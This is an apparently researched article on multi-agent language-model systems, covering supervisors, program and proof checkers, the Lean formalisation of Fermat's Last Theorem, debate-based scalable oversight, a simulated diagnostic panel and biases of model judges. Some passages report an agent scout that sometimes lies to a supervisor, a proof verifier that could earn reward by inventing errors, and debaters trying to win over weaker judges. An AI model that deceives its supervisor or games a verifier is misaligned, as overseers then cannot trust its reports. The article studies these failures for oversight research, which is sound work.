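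The predictions put the conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A simpler method that ignored the paths between agents reached 0.47. The model can also help locate where to make a repair. Disabling part of one agent's role left the team with an accuracy of about 17 percent, compared with 32 percent when intact. Restoring the instructions of the one agent the model identified brought accuracy back to about 31 percent. In a separate test, giving retrieved evidence to one chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16 percent more tokens.

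A supervisor also has to judge which reports to trust. Anthropic's August study tested this by having one agent make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. When workers handle separate parts of a task, their reports don't overlap, so a supervisor can't detect lies by comparing them.

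The same study tested the opposite problem, in which an honest agent knows something important and the group ignores it. Groups of four had to choose between two options when the facts they all shared favoured the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with only 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other Claude models. Mythos 5 did far better than the small Llama model that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested on a similar task, so this weakness may fade as models improve. However, a single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

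### What companies advise

Companies that build agents now mostly recommend starting with a single agent. Neubig made this case early, in *Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems* (2024), published by OpenHands, which makes a coding agent. Anthropic's October 2026 advice to move work back into one main agent is aimed mainly at businesses that give each department its own subagent. One company had a dozen specialist subagents in its customer service agent, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

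In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, Shazal and Koen (2026) use an online shop to illustrate the problem with dividing work among subagents. Helping a customer return an item may require the order history, the current basket and the product catalogue in one conversation. If each belongs to a different subagent, every handoff loses details, adds seconds and can use several times as many tokens. Shazal and Koen, who work with Anthropic's customers, instead recommend "skills", which are written instructions for a particular job that the main agent loads only when it needs them. The main agent follows these instructions itself, and it has already read the whole conversation.

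Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- The main agent's work measurably declines because its context window is too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can then discard.
- One agent struggles to choose among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

When a specialist service, such as a pharmacy, already has its own agent and legal requirements, Shazal and Koen suggest transferring the whole conversation to that agent until the job is done, instead of having a supervisor relay every message. Cognition's rule that only one agent makes changes is loosely similar.

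The evidence behind this advice is mostly private. Both Anthropic articles rely on comparisons at several large companies but don't name the companies or publish scores, costs or test questions. Shazal and Koen reported in September that a single agent with skills "consistently" produced better work, but the October article says "frequently". KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the October article, mentions one unnamed customer whose single agent was about twice as fast as its old team of agents.

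Published results support the advice on cost more clearly than the claim about quality. The closest match in Kim and colleagues' study is the office work benchmark, where an agent uses email, calendars and customer records. The supervised team completed 62 percent of the tasks and the single agent completed 63 percent. The team therefore used more computation without doing better, but the single agent was not noticeably better either. Kim and colleagues did not test an agent with skills, which might have scored higher than their plain one.

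## What changes when a program can check the answer?

If a program can recognise a right answer, a model has to find that answer only once. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty would usually get it wrong by voting among its attempts, but with a reliable test it can keep trying until one passes. The quality of the test is then the main limit. A test that passes a few wrong answers does little harm on easy problems but a lot on hard ones.

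### Why a test differs from another opinion

A second model checking an answer may share the first model's mistake, and a fluent argument can persuade it. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected result, while a proof checker applies fixed rules to every step of a proof. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect either check, and these tools rarely fail for the same reasons as the model.

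This also limits the argument that agents who have all read the same material can't add information by talking to each other, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves only for systems without outside feedback. A hidden test suite provides such feedback because it contains expected outputs that the model has never seen. A proof checker has no special information about the theorem, but it reliably follows thousands of small steps without skipping one, which models do unreliably.

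Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

probability that at least one attempt is right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being right, 60 independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 95 percent of the time. On average only three of the 60 are right, so a wrong answer that appears more often would beat the right one in a vote.

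As with voting, a model's average benchmark score is not enough to predict how much repeated attempts will help. If a model can only ever solve the same 5 problems out of 100, it will still solve only 5 after 60 attempts at each problem.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

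p / (p + (1 − p)f)

When p and f are both 0.05, that is 0.05/0.0975, or 51 percent. The checker accepts only one wrong answer in twenty, but nearly half of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers outnumber right ones 19 to 1. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that are right for other values of p and f.

| Attempts that are right | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
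|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 | 98 |
| 1% | 17 | 50 | 91 |

More attempts don't solve this. Sixty attempts at p = 0.05 almost always produce an answer the checker accepts, but the first accepted answer is still wrong about half the time. About three of the accepted answers are right and agree with each other, so a vote may help if the three or so wrong ones differ. The vote doesn't help if the wrong answers all exploit the same flaw in the test.

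Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects half of the right answers roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, which costs money, but it doesn't by itself make anyone believe something false.

### Fresh attempts or one long one?

A model with a test available can spend its budget on many fresh attempts or on one attempt that it keeps testing and revising. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared the two on 216 problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests and judges submitted programs automatically. The problems were newer than the models. Each method could spend $2 per problem or, in a separate comparison, make 50 model calls:

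- Independent attempts: each call writes a complete program from scratch.
- One agent: SWE-agent, a coding agent, writes, runs and debugs its program in a terminal until the budget runs out.
- Three agents: three separate SWE-agent runs get a third of the budget each.

Independent attempts solved the most problems at every spending level in all three of the site's difficulty divisions. They also solved the most when the researchers counted calls instead of dollars, so the agent's higher cost per call can't fully explain the difference.

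The agent's failed runs suggest another reason. GPT-4.1 classified the failures, and the most common cause it identified was an algorithm that was too slow for the problem (19.3 percent). In another 7.4 percent, the agent kept adjusting the same wrong approach. Contest problems often depend on one good idea, and a fresh attempt gives the agent a new chance to start with it, while a long run keeps building on its first idea.

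Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If a method costs c dollars per try and succeeds with probability p, the best one to repeat on a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

For example, suppose one call costs 4 cents and succeeds 5 percent of the time, while an agent run costs $2 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The call scores 1.28 and the agent 0.46. Although the agent is twelve times as likely to succeed per try, $2 buys 50 calls, and at least one of them succeeds 92 percent of the time. The same rule can favour stopping an agent early and starting again. In the researchers' measurements, an agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls because its conversation kept getting longer.

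The comparison depends heavily on the contest judge. A problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any attempt, so making 50 attempts gave up to 50 chances to pass, while one agent run ended in one solution. Some of the advantage of the 50 attempts may therefore come from submitting more solutions to the judge. In a real contest, wrong submissions carry a penalty, and outside a contest there may be no judge.

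Dong and Shigida also tested only one agent framework, and their problems were short enough to fit on a page. Fixing a fault in a large codebase requires finding the right files first, which a single call without tools can't do. If a single call has zero probability of success, repeating it won't help.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

A proof with tens of thousands of parts is far too long to keep attempting in full. A checker lets agents keep each part that passes and retry only the rest. The largest published example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising such a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean.

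Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in August 2026, in a proof that the company published in September. The proof has 29,511 theorems. If the agents had got each one right 99.9 percent of the time and nothing had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been less than one in a trillion.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform Anthropic then adopted.

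The platform, Prove2Me, gave them a shared graph of statements. The work went roughly like this:

1. An agent takes a statement that is too hard to prove directly and splits it into smaller statements.
2. Other agents usually check that the new statements are true as written.
3. Any agent can ask the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on, and search plain-language descriptions for results it can reuse.
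4. An agent writes a proof, which may assume the smaller statements, and Lean checks it.
5. When every statement below a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The graph let agents work in parallel without editing the same files. It also served as memory, since an agent whose context window had filled up, or a new agent, could check it to see what work remained.

Humans contributed very little mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, sent occasional notes on priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, records that on the morning of the fifth day the agents allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of Mazur's argument, but finished it that evening. On the tenth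 day, one agent took just over two hours to complete a step that another had estimated would take weeks.

The run used about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the price of its newer model as $40 per million, at which the run's output would cost $240,000. This estimate is rough because it excludes the text the agents read and because the run used an internal model with no list price.

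### What Lean caught and what it could not

Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, but it doesn't report that a statement is false, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. The agents reviewed each other's statements to prevent this, but they made mistakes. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) after arguing for a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof.

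That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning, found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and withdrew its approval.

In both cases, two agents running the same model disagreed, and the one that found the error was right, so a second opinion from the same model can be valuable. Reviewers also missed some errors. Bad reviews could waste time but couldn't make the result wrong, because Lean would have kept a false lemma out of the finished proof. The supervised teams described earlier had no such protection against a plausible but wrong name in a worker's report.

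The platform marked a theorem "proved" after checking its proof separately, assuming that the smaller statements it relied on were true. This can't rule out a circle in which two theorems each rely on the other. One of the agents pointed this out to the team 25 minutes after the last proof passed, and advised against calling the theorem formalised yet. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built everything as one project. That build would have failed if the proof had contained a placeholder or any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

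A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing if someone has written the theorem or its definitions incorrectly in Lean. Anthropic therefore ran a separate tool, comparator, which confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator too. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, he reports that "it checks out". He adds that the result shows essentially nothing new about the mathematics, which he was already 99.9 percent sure was right, but a lot about what machines can now formalise.

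Proof checkers have bugs as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean. For one piece of text, Lean's ordinary evaluator gave an empty result, while its faster compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Lean can prove any statement from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault involved within hours and the remaining mismatch between the evaluator and the compiled code within five days.

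This bug probably doesn't threaten the agents' proof. Lean normally lists a reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, and their proof has no extra axioms. Anthropic also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent version of Lean's core written by other programmers in another language, and nanoda accepted the whole proof. A second checker is useful because its errors are likely to differ from the first's, while a second language model often makes the same errors as the first.

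The proof is untidy, and none of these checks tests for that. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This repetition results from letting each agent prove its part in isolation. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 files needed individual repair. The major theorems also appear only in the special cases this proof needs, so other mathematicians can't simply reuse them.

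### One lead and 999 helpers

In November 2026, Barry Zhang, Peng and colleagues reported the 1,000-agent run mentioned earlier, which used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first one and produced a proof a seventh as long.

The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Each had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk or processing power in more than half of the trials with 100 agents. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. When an agent finished a proof, it submitted the code to a shared repository, where a grading program checked it.

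One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt's instructions were for the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and for the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The only outside messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged the lead to keep going.

It's hard to say how much this hierarchy contributed. The team started with 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones leading to it), the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of a supervisor's job, and much of that work was done before the lead began. Helpers could also claim tasks through the database, so the lead may not have assigned them all.

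The savings over the first run may have come from the newer model, the larger team, the different tools, or the plan and finished parts that the first run left behind. A fair test of the hierarchy would give 1,000 equal agents the same database and milestones but no lead. Teams with a chief executive did no better than others in Anthropic's online game experiment, which is a reason not to assume that the lead made the difference.

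No published run also seems to have given a single agent the same budget, so neither result shows that a team formalises proofs more efficiently. The team's clearest advantage is speed. A third of six billion tokens, or two billion, over 28.7 hours is about 19,000 tokens a second. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need more than seven months to write as much. It would also fill its context window many times over, so it would need a written record of the project, as the team did.

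### When the checker is another model

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read, so several groups have built loops in which one model call writes a proof and another looks for errors in it. These loops differ from the self-review described earlier mainly in effort, as they check each proof many times and discard those that fail.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop from prompts alone and tried it on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The same model plays every part:

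1. It writes a solution, then tries to improve it.
2. In the role of verifier, it lists the problems it finds, separating critical errors from steps that lack justification.
3. It can review that list and remove mistaken objections.
4. It corrects the solution and returns to the second step.
5. The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row and gives up on one that still has major problems after ten rounds.

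With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. When a judge instead picked the best of 32 ordinary attempts, the same models earned between 21 and 38 percent of the points. The two methods didn't use the same amount of computation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checking and how much from the extra work.

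Requiring a proof to pass five checks helps a lot if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If the verifier passes a flawed proof 30 percent of the time, that proof will pass all five checks only 0.2 percent of the time. But a sound proof that passes each check 90 percent of the time will pass all five only 59 percent of the time, so the loop also rejects many good proofs. Repeated checks don't help if the model can't detect a certain flaw at all, because it will miss the flaw every time.

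*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains the verifier instead of only prompting it. Human experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching their scores. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right low score while describing errors that weren't there. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model to check whether the verifier's objections were real. That raised the average quality of the verifier's criticism from 0.85 to 0.96 on their scale.

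The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a model to write proofs and to assess them honestly. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. On the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It rewrites the best ones using the criticism, and repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks or it reaches 16 rounds. It too solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students.

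Olympiad problems are well posed and have known solutions. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, faced a harder test. It has a generator that proposes a solution in ordinary language, a verifier that examines it, and a reviser that fixes small faults. If the faults are serious, the work goes back to the generator. Aletheia can also report that it has failed.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 questions listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Human experts then graded the answers that passed the automatic checks. Of the 200 answers they could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and some of those 13 questions had already been solved in the literature.

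This matches the pattern in the table above, where even a fairly careful verifier passes more wrong proofs than right ones when few of the attempts are right. Lean would have rejected formal versions of the 137 wrong proofs, but it might well have accepted the other 50, because their reasoning was valid even though the agent had misread the question.

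## What does deliberation add when the answer cannot be checked?

Many important questions have no test suite or proof checker. A diagnosis or a research idea may prove right or wrong only months later, and someone has to decide what to do before then. Deliberation could produce a better answer, which was the aim of the debates between equals described earlier, or it could help a judge who knows less than the debaters decide which of them to believe.

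Debate helps a judge who can't check the answer most when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge can't see. When the judge is a model with the same information as the debaters, the results are mixed. In medicine, a panel of simulated doctors added about 4 points to a strong model's accuracy on hard cases and almost nothing on emergency cases.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems stronger than themselves. Two AI debaters defend opposing answers in short turns, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy for winning.

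Suppose a company has 1,024 invoices and the judge has time to open only one. One debater states a total and the other says it is wrong. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one subtotal is wrong. The second debater picks a wrong half, the first splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice. The judge opens it and settles the dispute.

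Irving and colleagues also made this argument using complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A single adviser who gives the same judge a written proof can only convince the judge about problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

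As the invoice example shows, the argument holds only if the question breaks into parts, the judge can check the last part, and the debaters don't collude. The honest debater must also find the wrong half. A debater who knows that the total is wrong but can't locate the mistake may lose to a dishonest opponent.

That last condition is very demanding in the original theory. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. A process with 300 yes-or-no choices has more possible paths than there are atoms in the observable universe. The paper's protocols let the honest debater win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can take exponentially many.

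These results apply to ideal judges, and a real judge may prefer the more confident speaker. The 2018 paper tested debate only on images of handwritten digits, and said significant research was needed to learn whether debate works with human judges.

### What happened with real judges

The first large tests used reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, assigned to be wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. Many mistakes in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation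 as Interactive Proof* (2026). An opponent in a debate could have quoted that evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and only the debaters could read the story. Without help, model judges were right 48 percent of the time and human judges 60 percent. After a debate, these figures rose to 76 and 88 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

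Persuasive skill has the opposite effect when there is no opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on tasks where the judge could not see the text the debaters saw, but had mixed results on the others.

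Much of the gain in the reading tests therefore probably came from the quotations. A judge who could read the story might not need a debate, just as a single model with all the evidence did far better than five agents that had to share it.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50 percent of the time, while one who always believes a model with 90 percent accuracy is right 90 percent of the time. Beating consultancy therefore shows that debate protects against an adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer, but not that debate is better than trusting a good model.

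Double consultancy is a harder baseline, in which two consultants argue for opposing answers but never reply to each other. It was the strongest baseline in one of the 2024 studies that *Confirmation bias* describes. It separates the benefit of hearing both sides from that of rebuttal, much as a vote without messages does for debates between equals.

Newer results vary with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that their prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate. Human judges improved, but most model judges showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9.

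The repair and breakage rates help explain why two judges with nearly the same starting accuracy ended up so far apart. GPT-5.2 must have corrected at least 37 percent of its wrong answers, even if the debate never misled it. Sonnet 4 must have changed at least 7 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, which means the debate sometimes made the wrong side more convincing. The evidence for Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy is weaker (p = 0.068), so the drop could be due to chance.

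An adversarial format may also be too hard for weak judges to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with this format than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The paper suggests that stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict. This pattern is tentative because the comparison used only one pair of models.

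The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of oversight in four games. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in the debate game, but its success rate fell in all four as the stronger system improved. The 2026 paper uses a weak judge's verdicts as rewards for training a stronger model. The judge's mistakes could do more harm in training than in a single decision, because the stronger model would learn to repeat whatever had wrongly persuaded the judge.

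### A panel of doctors played by one model

Diagnosis is a natural use for deliberation, since a doctor may settle on a first impression too early and a colleague may notice. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) imitates a team of colleagues. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
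- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

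After discussing the case, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis.

A simple calculation shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose the panel gives scurvy a probability of 10 percent, and a test is positive for 90 percent of patients who have scurvy and 5 percent of those who don't. After a positive result, the probability is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

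A test that is equally likely to be positive either way would leave it at 10 percent. If the panel never considers scurvy, it probably won't order the test.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences. A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the panel orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

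One case involved a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

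In a case from the 2025 paper, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in all, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

In both cases, the discussion changed which evidence the model collected. This is an advantage over most of the debates described earlier, where the agents could only reinterpret the same question. However, the average gain is smaller than these chosen examples suggest.

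### How much the panel adds

In October 2026, *Science* published new results for MAI-DxO. Antipov (2026) reports in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* that the panel running on GPT-5 was right in 83.2 percent of the 304 cases. Physicians with access to reference works and the internet were right in 36.1 percent, and those without in 22.3 percent. The physicians were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams would often handle such cases.

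GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent without the panel. So about 43 points of the system's 47-point lead over the physicians came from the model, and 4 came from the panel. The table adds results for other models, taken from the 2025 paper and from Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news report. The figures are percentages of the 304 cases.

| Model | Simple prompt | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025 paper) | 78.6 | 81.9 |
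| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 72 | almost 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | almost 69 |

For GPT-5, the difference is about 13 cases. The gain for o3 is similar but not statistically significant, while the gains for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are much larger.

The comparison doesn't isolate deliberation, because the two conditions also had different instructions. In the 2025 paper, the simple prompt explained how to order tests and ask questions, and told the model to gather enough information for a diagnosis. Unlike the five-doctor prompt, it didn't ask for a ranked list of possible diagnoses or for evidence against the leading one. A model could provide both without simulating a panel of doctors.

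GPT-5.5's results give reason to suspect that the instructions matter. It scored about 7 points lower than the older GPT-5 when both used the simple prompt, but about 4 points higher when both used the panel. The newer model is unlikely to have less medical knowledge, but it may have handled the simple prompt badly, for example by giving a diagnosis too early. A better test would give one doctor all five sets of instructions, or remove only Dr. Challenger and measure how far accuracy falls.

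Extra attempts helped about as much as the panel did. In the 2025 paper, adding one panel to o3 raised its score by 3.3 points, to 81.9 percent. Running several panels in parallel on each case, then having a final panel choose among their diagnoses, raised it another 3.6 points, to 85.5 percent. The paper doesn't report how o3 would score without a panel if it made several attempts and took a vote.

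On 325 emergency department cases, the panel was right 80.3 percent of the time and the physicians 46.8 percent. But Begeek reports that the panel barely changed GPT-5's accuracy or costs on these cases, and that GPT-5.5's gain disappeared too. GPT-5 got about a fifth of them wrong, so it had room to improve. Perhaps these cases have fewer misleading first impressions for a challenger to correct.

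The panel's savings on the hard cases are more impressive. GPT-5 alone ordered about $8,400 of tests per case, the panel $5,431 and the physicians $4,725. With a strict budget, the panel spent $1,303 and was right 79.6 percent of the time, matching the accuracy of GPT-5 alone for less than a sixth of the cost. Some of the savings may again be due to the instructions, since the simple prompt in the 2025 paper never mentioned cost.

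Every patient in the hard cases was ill, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Among ordinary patients, many of whom have nothing serious, a challenger that keeps raising rare diseases could lead to unnecessary tests. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital. Patients will receive their normal care and also talk to the system, and specialists will compare its conclusions with the doctors' decisions.

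### A tournament of research ideas

Unlike a medical case in a benchmark, which has a published diagnosis, a new scientific hypothesis has no answer key, so a system that proposes hundreds of them needs another way to choose. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a tournament. A scientist states a research goal, and a supervisor assigns work to agents that generate hypotheses, review and rank them, and improve the best. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, and for the leading ones it simulates a debate between scientists before choosing a winner.

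The results feed into an Elo rating, a system from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

With a lead of 200 points, this is 76 percent. A hypothesis gains points by winning, and more if its opponent had a higher rating.

An Elo rating measures how often the judge picks a hypothesis over its rivals. In chess the rules determine the winner, but here a model does, and its choices may have little to do with the truth. If it picked the longer of two equally good hypotheses 76 percent of the time, the system would eventually rate the longer one 200 points higher because of length alone. More matches would make the rating more precise without removing the bias.

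Google checked the ratings against GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time. This suggests that the ratings are informative, but each question has one correct option that experts have already agreed on. A judge that recognises that option may still be poor at predicting which new ideas experiments will support.

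Laboratory tests supported some of the system's proposals, including existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. But experts helped choose which proposals to test, so the results show that the system can produce useful ideas but not that its highest-rated ideas are the best. To test the ratings directly, a laboratory would have to test random samples of high-rated and low-rated hypotheses without knowing which were which.

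### How model judges go wrong

Model judges have several known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured three of them by having models compare pairs of answers.

One bias was towards answers in a particular position. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65 percent of the time. Another was towards longer answers. The researchers padded answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained, and GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9 percent of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model did so in 91 percent. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to be sure. As in the debates with GPT-3.5 that GPT-4 judged, a model may have preferred its own answers because they were better.

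A common remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts match. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. If the order is chosen at random, a single comparison is right 70 percent of the time. With both orders, and assuming the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins both comparisons 45 percent of the time and the worse one wins both 5 percent of the time. In the other 50 percent, the verdicts conflict and the case stays undecided. The judge is then right in 90 percent of the cases it decides, but it uses twice as many calls.

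Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones, because the longer answer is longer in both positions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated statistically which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This raised the correlation between the judge's rankings of models and rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Using a judge from a different company than the models being judged can reduce favouritism towards the judge's own text, though models from different companies may still share other preferences.

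These figures come from old models, and padding may have less effect on newer judges, but presentation still seems to matter. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which the style of each speech changes but its evidence and conclusion have to stay the same. If the verdict also changes, style is the likely cause.

Giving the judge a reference answer is the most effective remedy where one is available. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve mathematics problems itself before grading other models' solutions, its grading errors fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

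Nori and colleagues did more to check the judge that marked MAI-DxO's diagnoses. The judge was o3, which also played the doctors, so it might have favoured its own work. But it had the published diagnosis and a scoring guide written by physicians, who then graded 112 diagnoses themselves. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Neither a judge choosing between untested hypotheses nor an expert reviewing its choices has a published answer to check against.

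## Do the written steps show where the reasoning went wrong?

The written steps show some kinds of error much better than others. A slip in a long calculation is usually visible, because the model had to write the calculation out to do it. But a model can also follow a suggestion in its prompt without mentioning it, and give some other reason for its answer in the steps. Teams of agents leave longer records, in which the cause of a failure is hard to find. In one 2026 test, the best method identified the faulty step in only a third of failed runs.

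### Testing whether the steps are the real reasons

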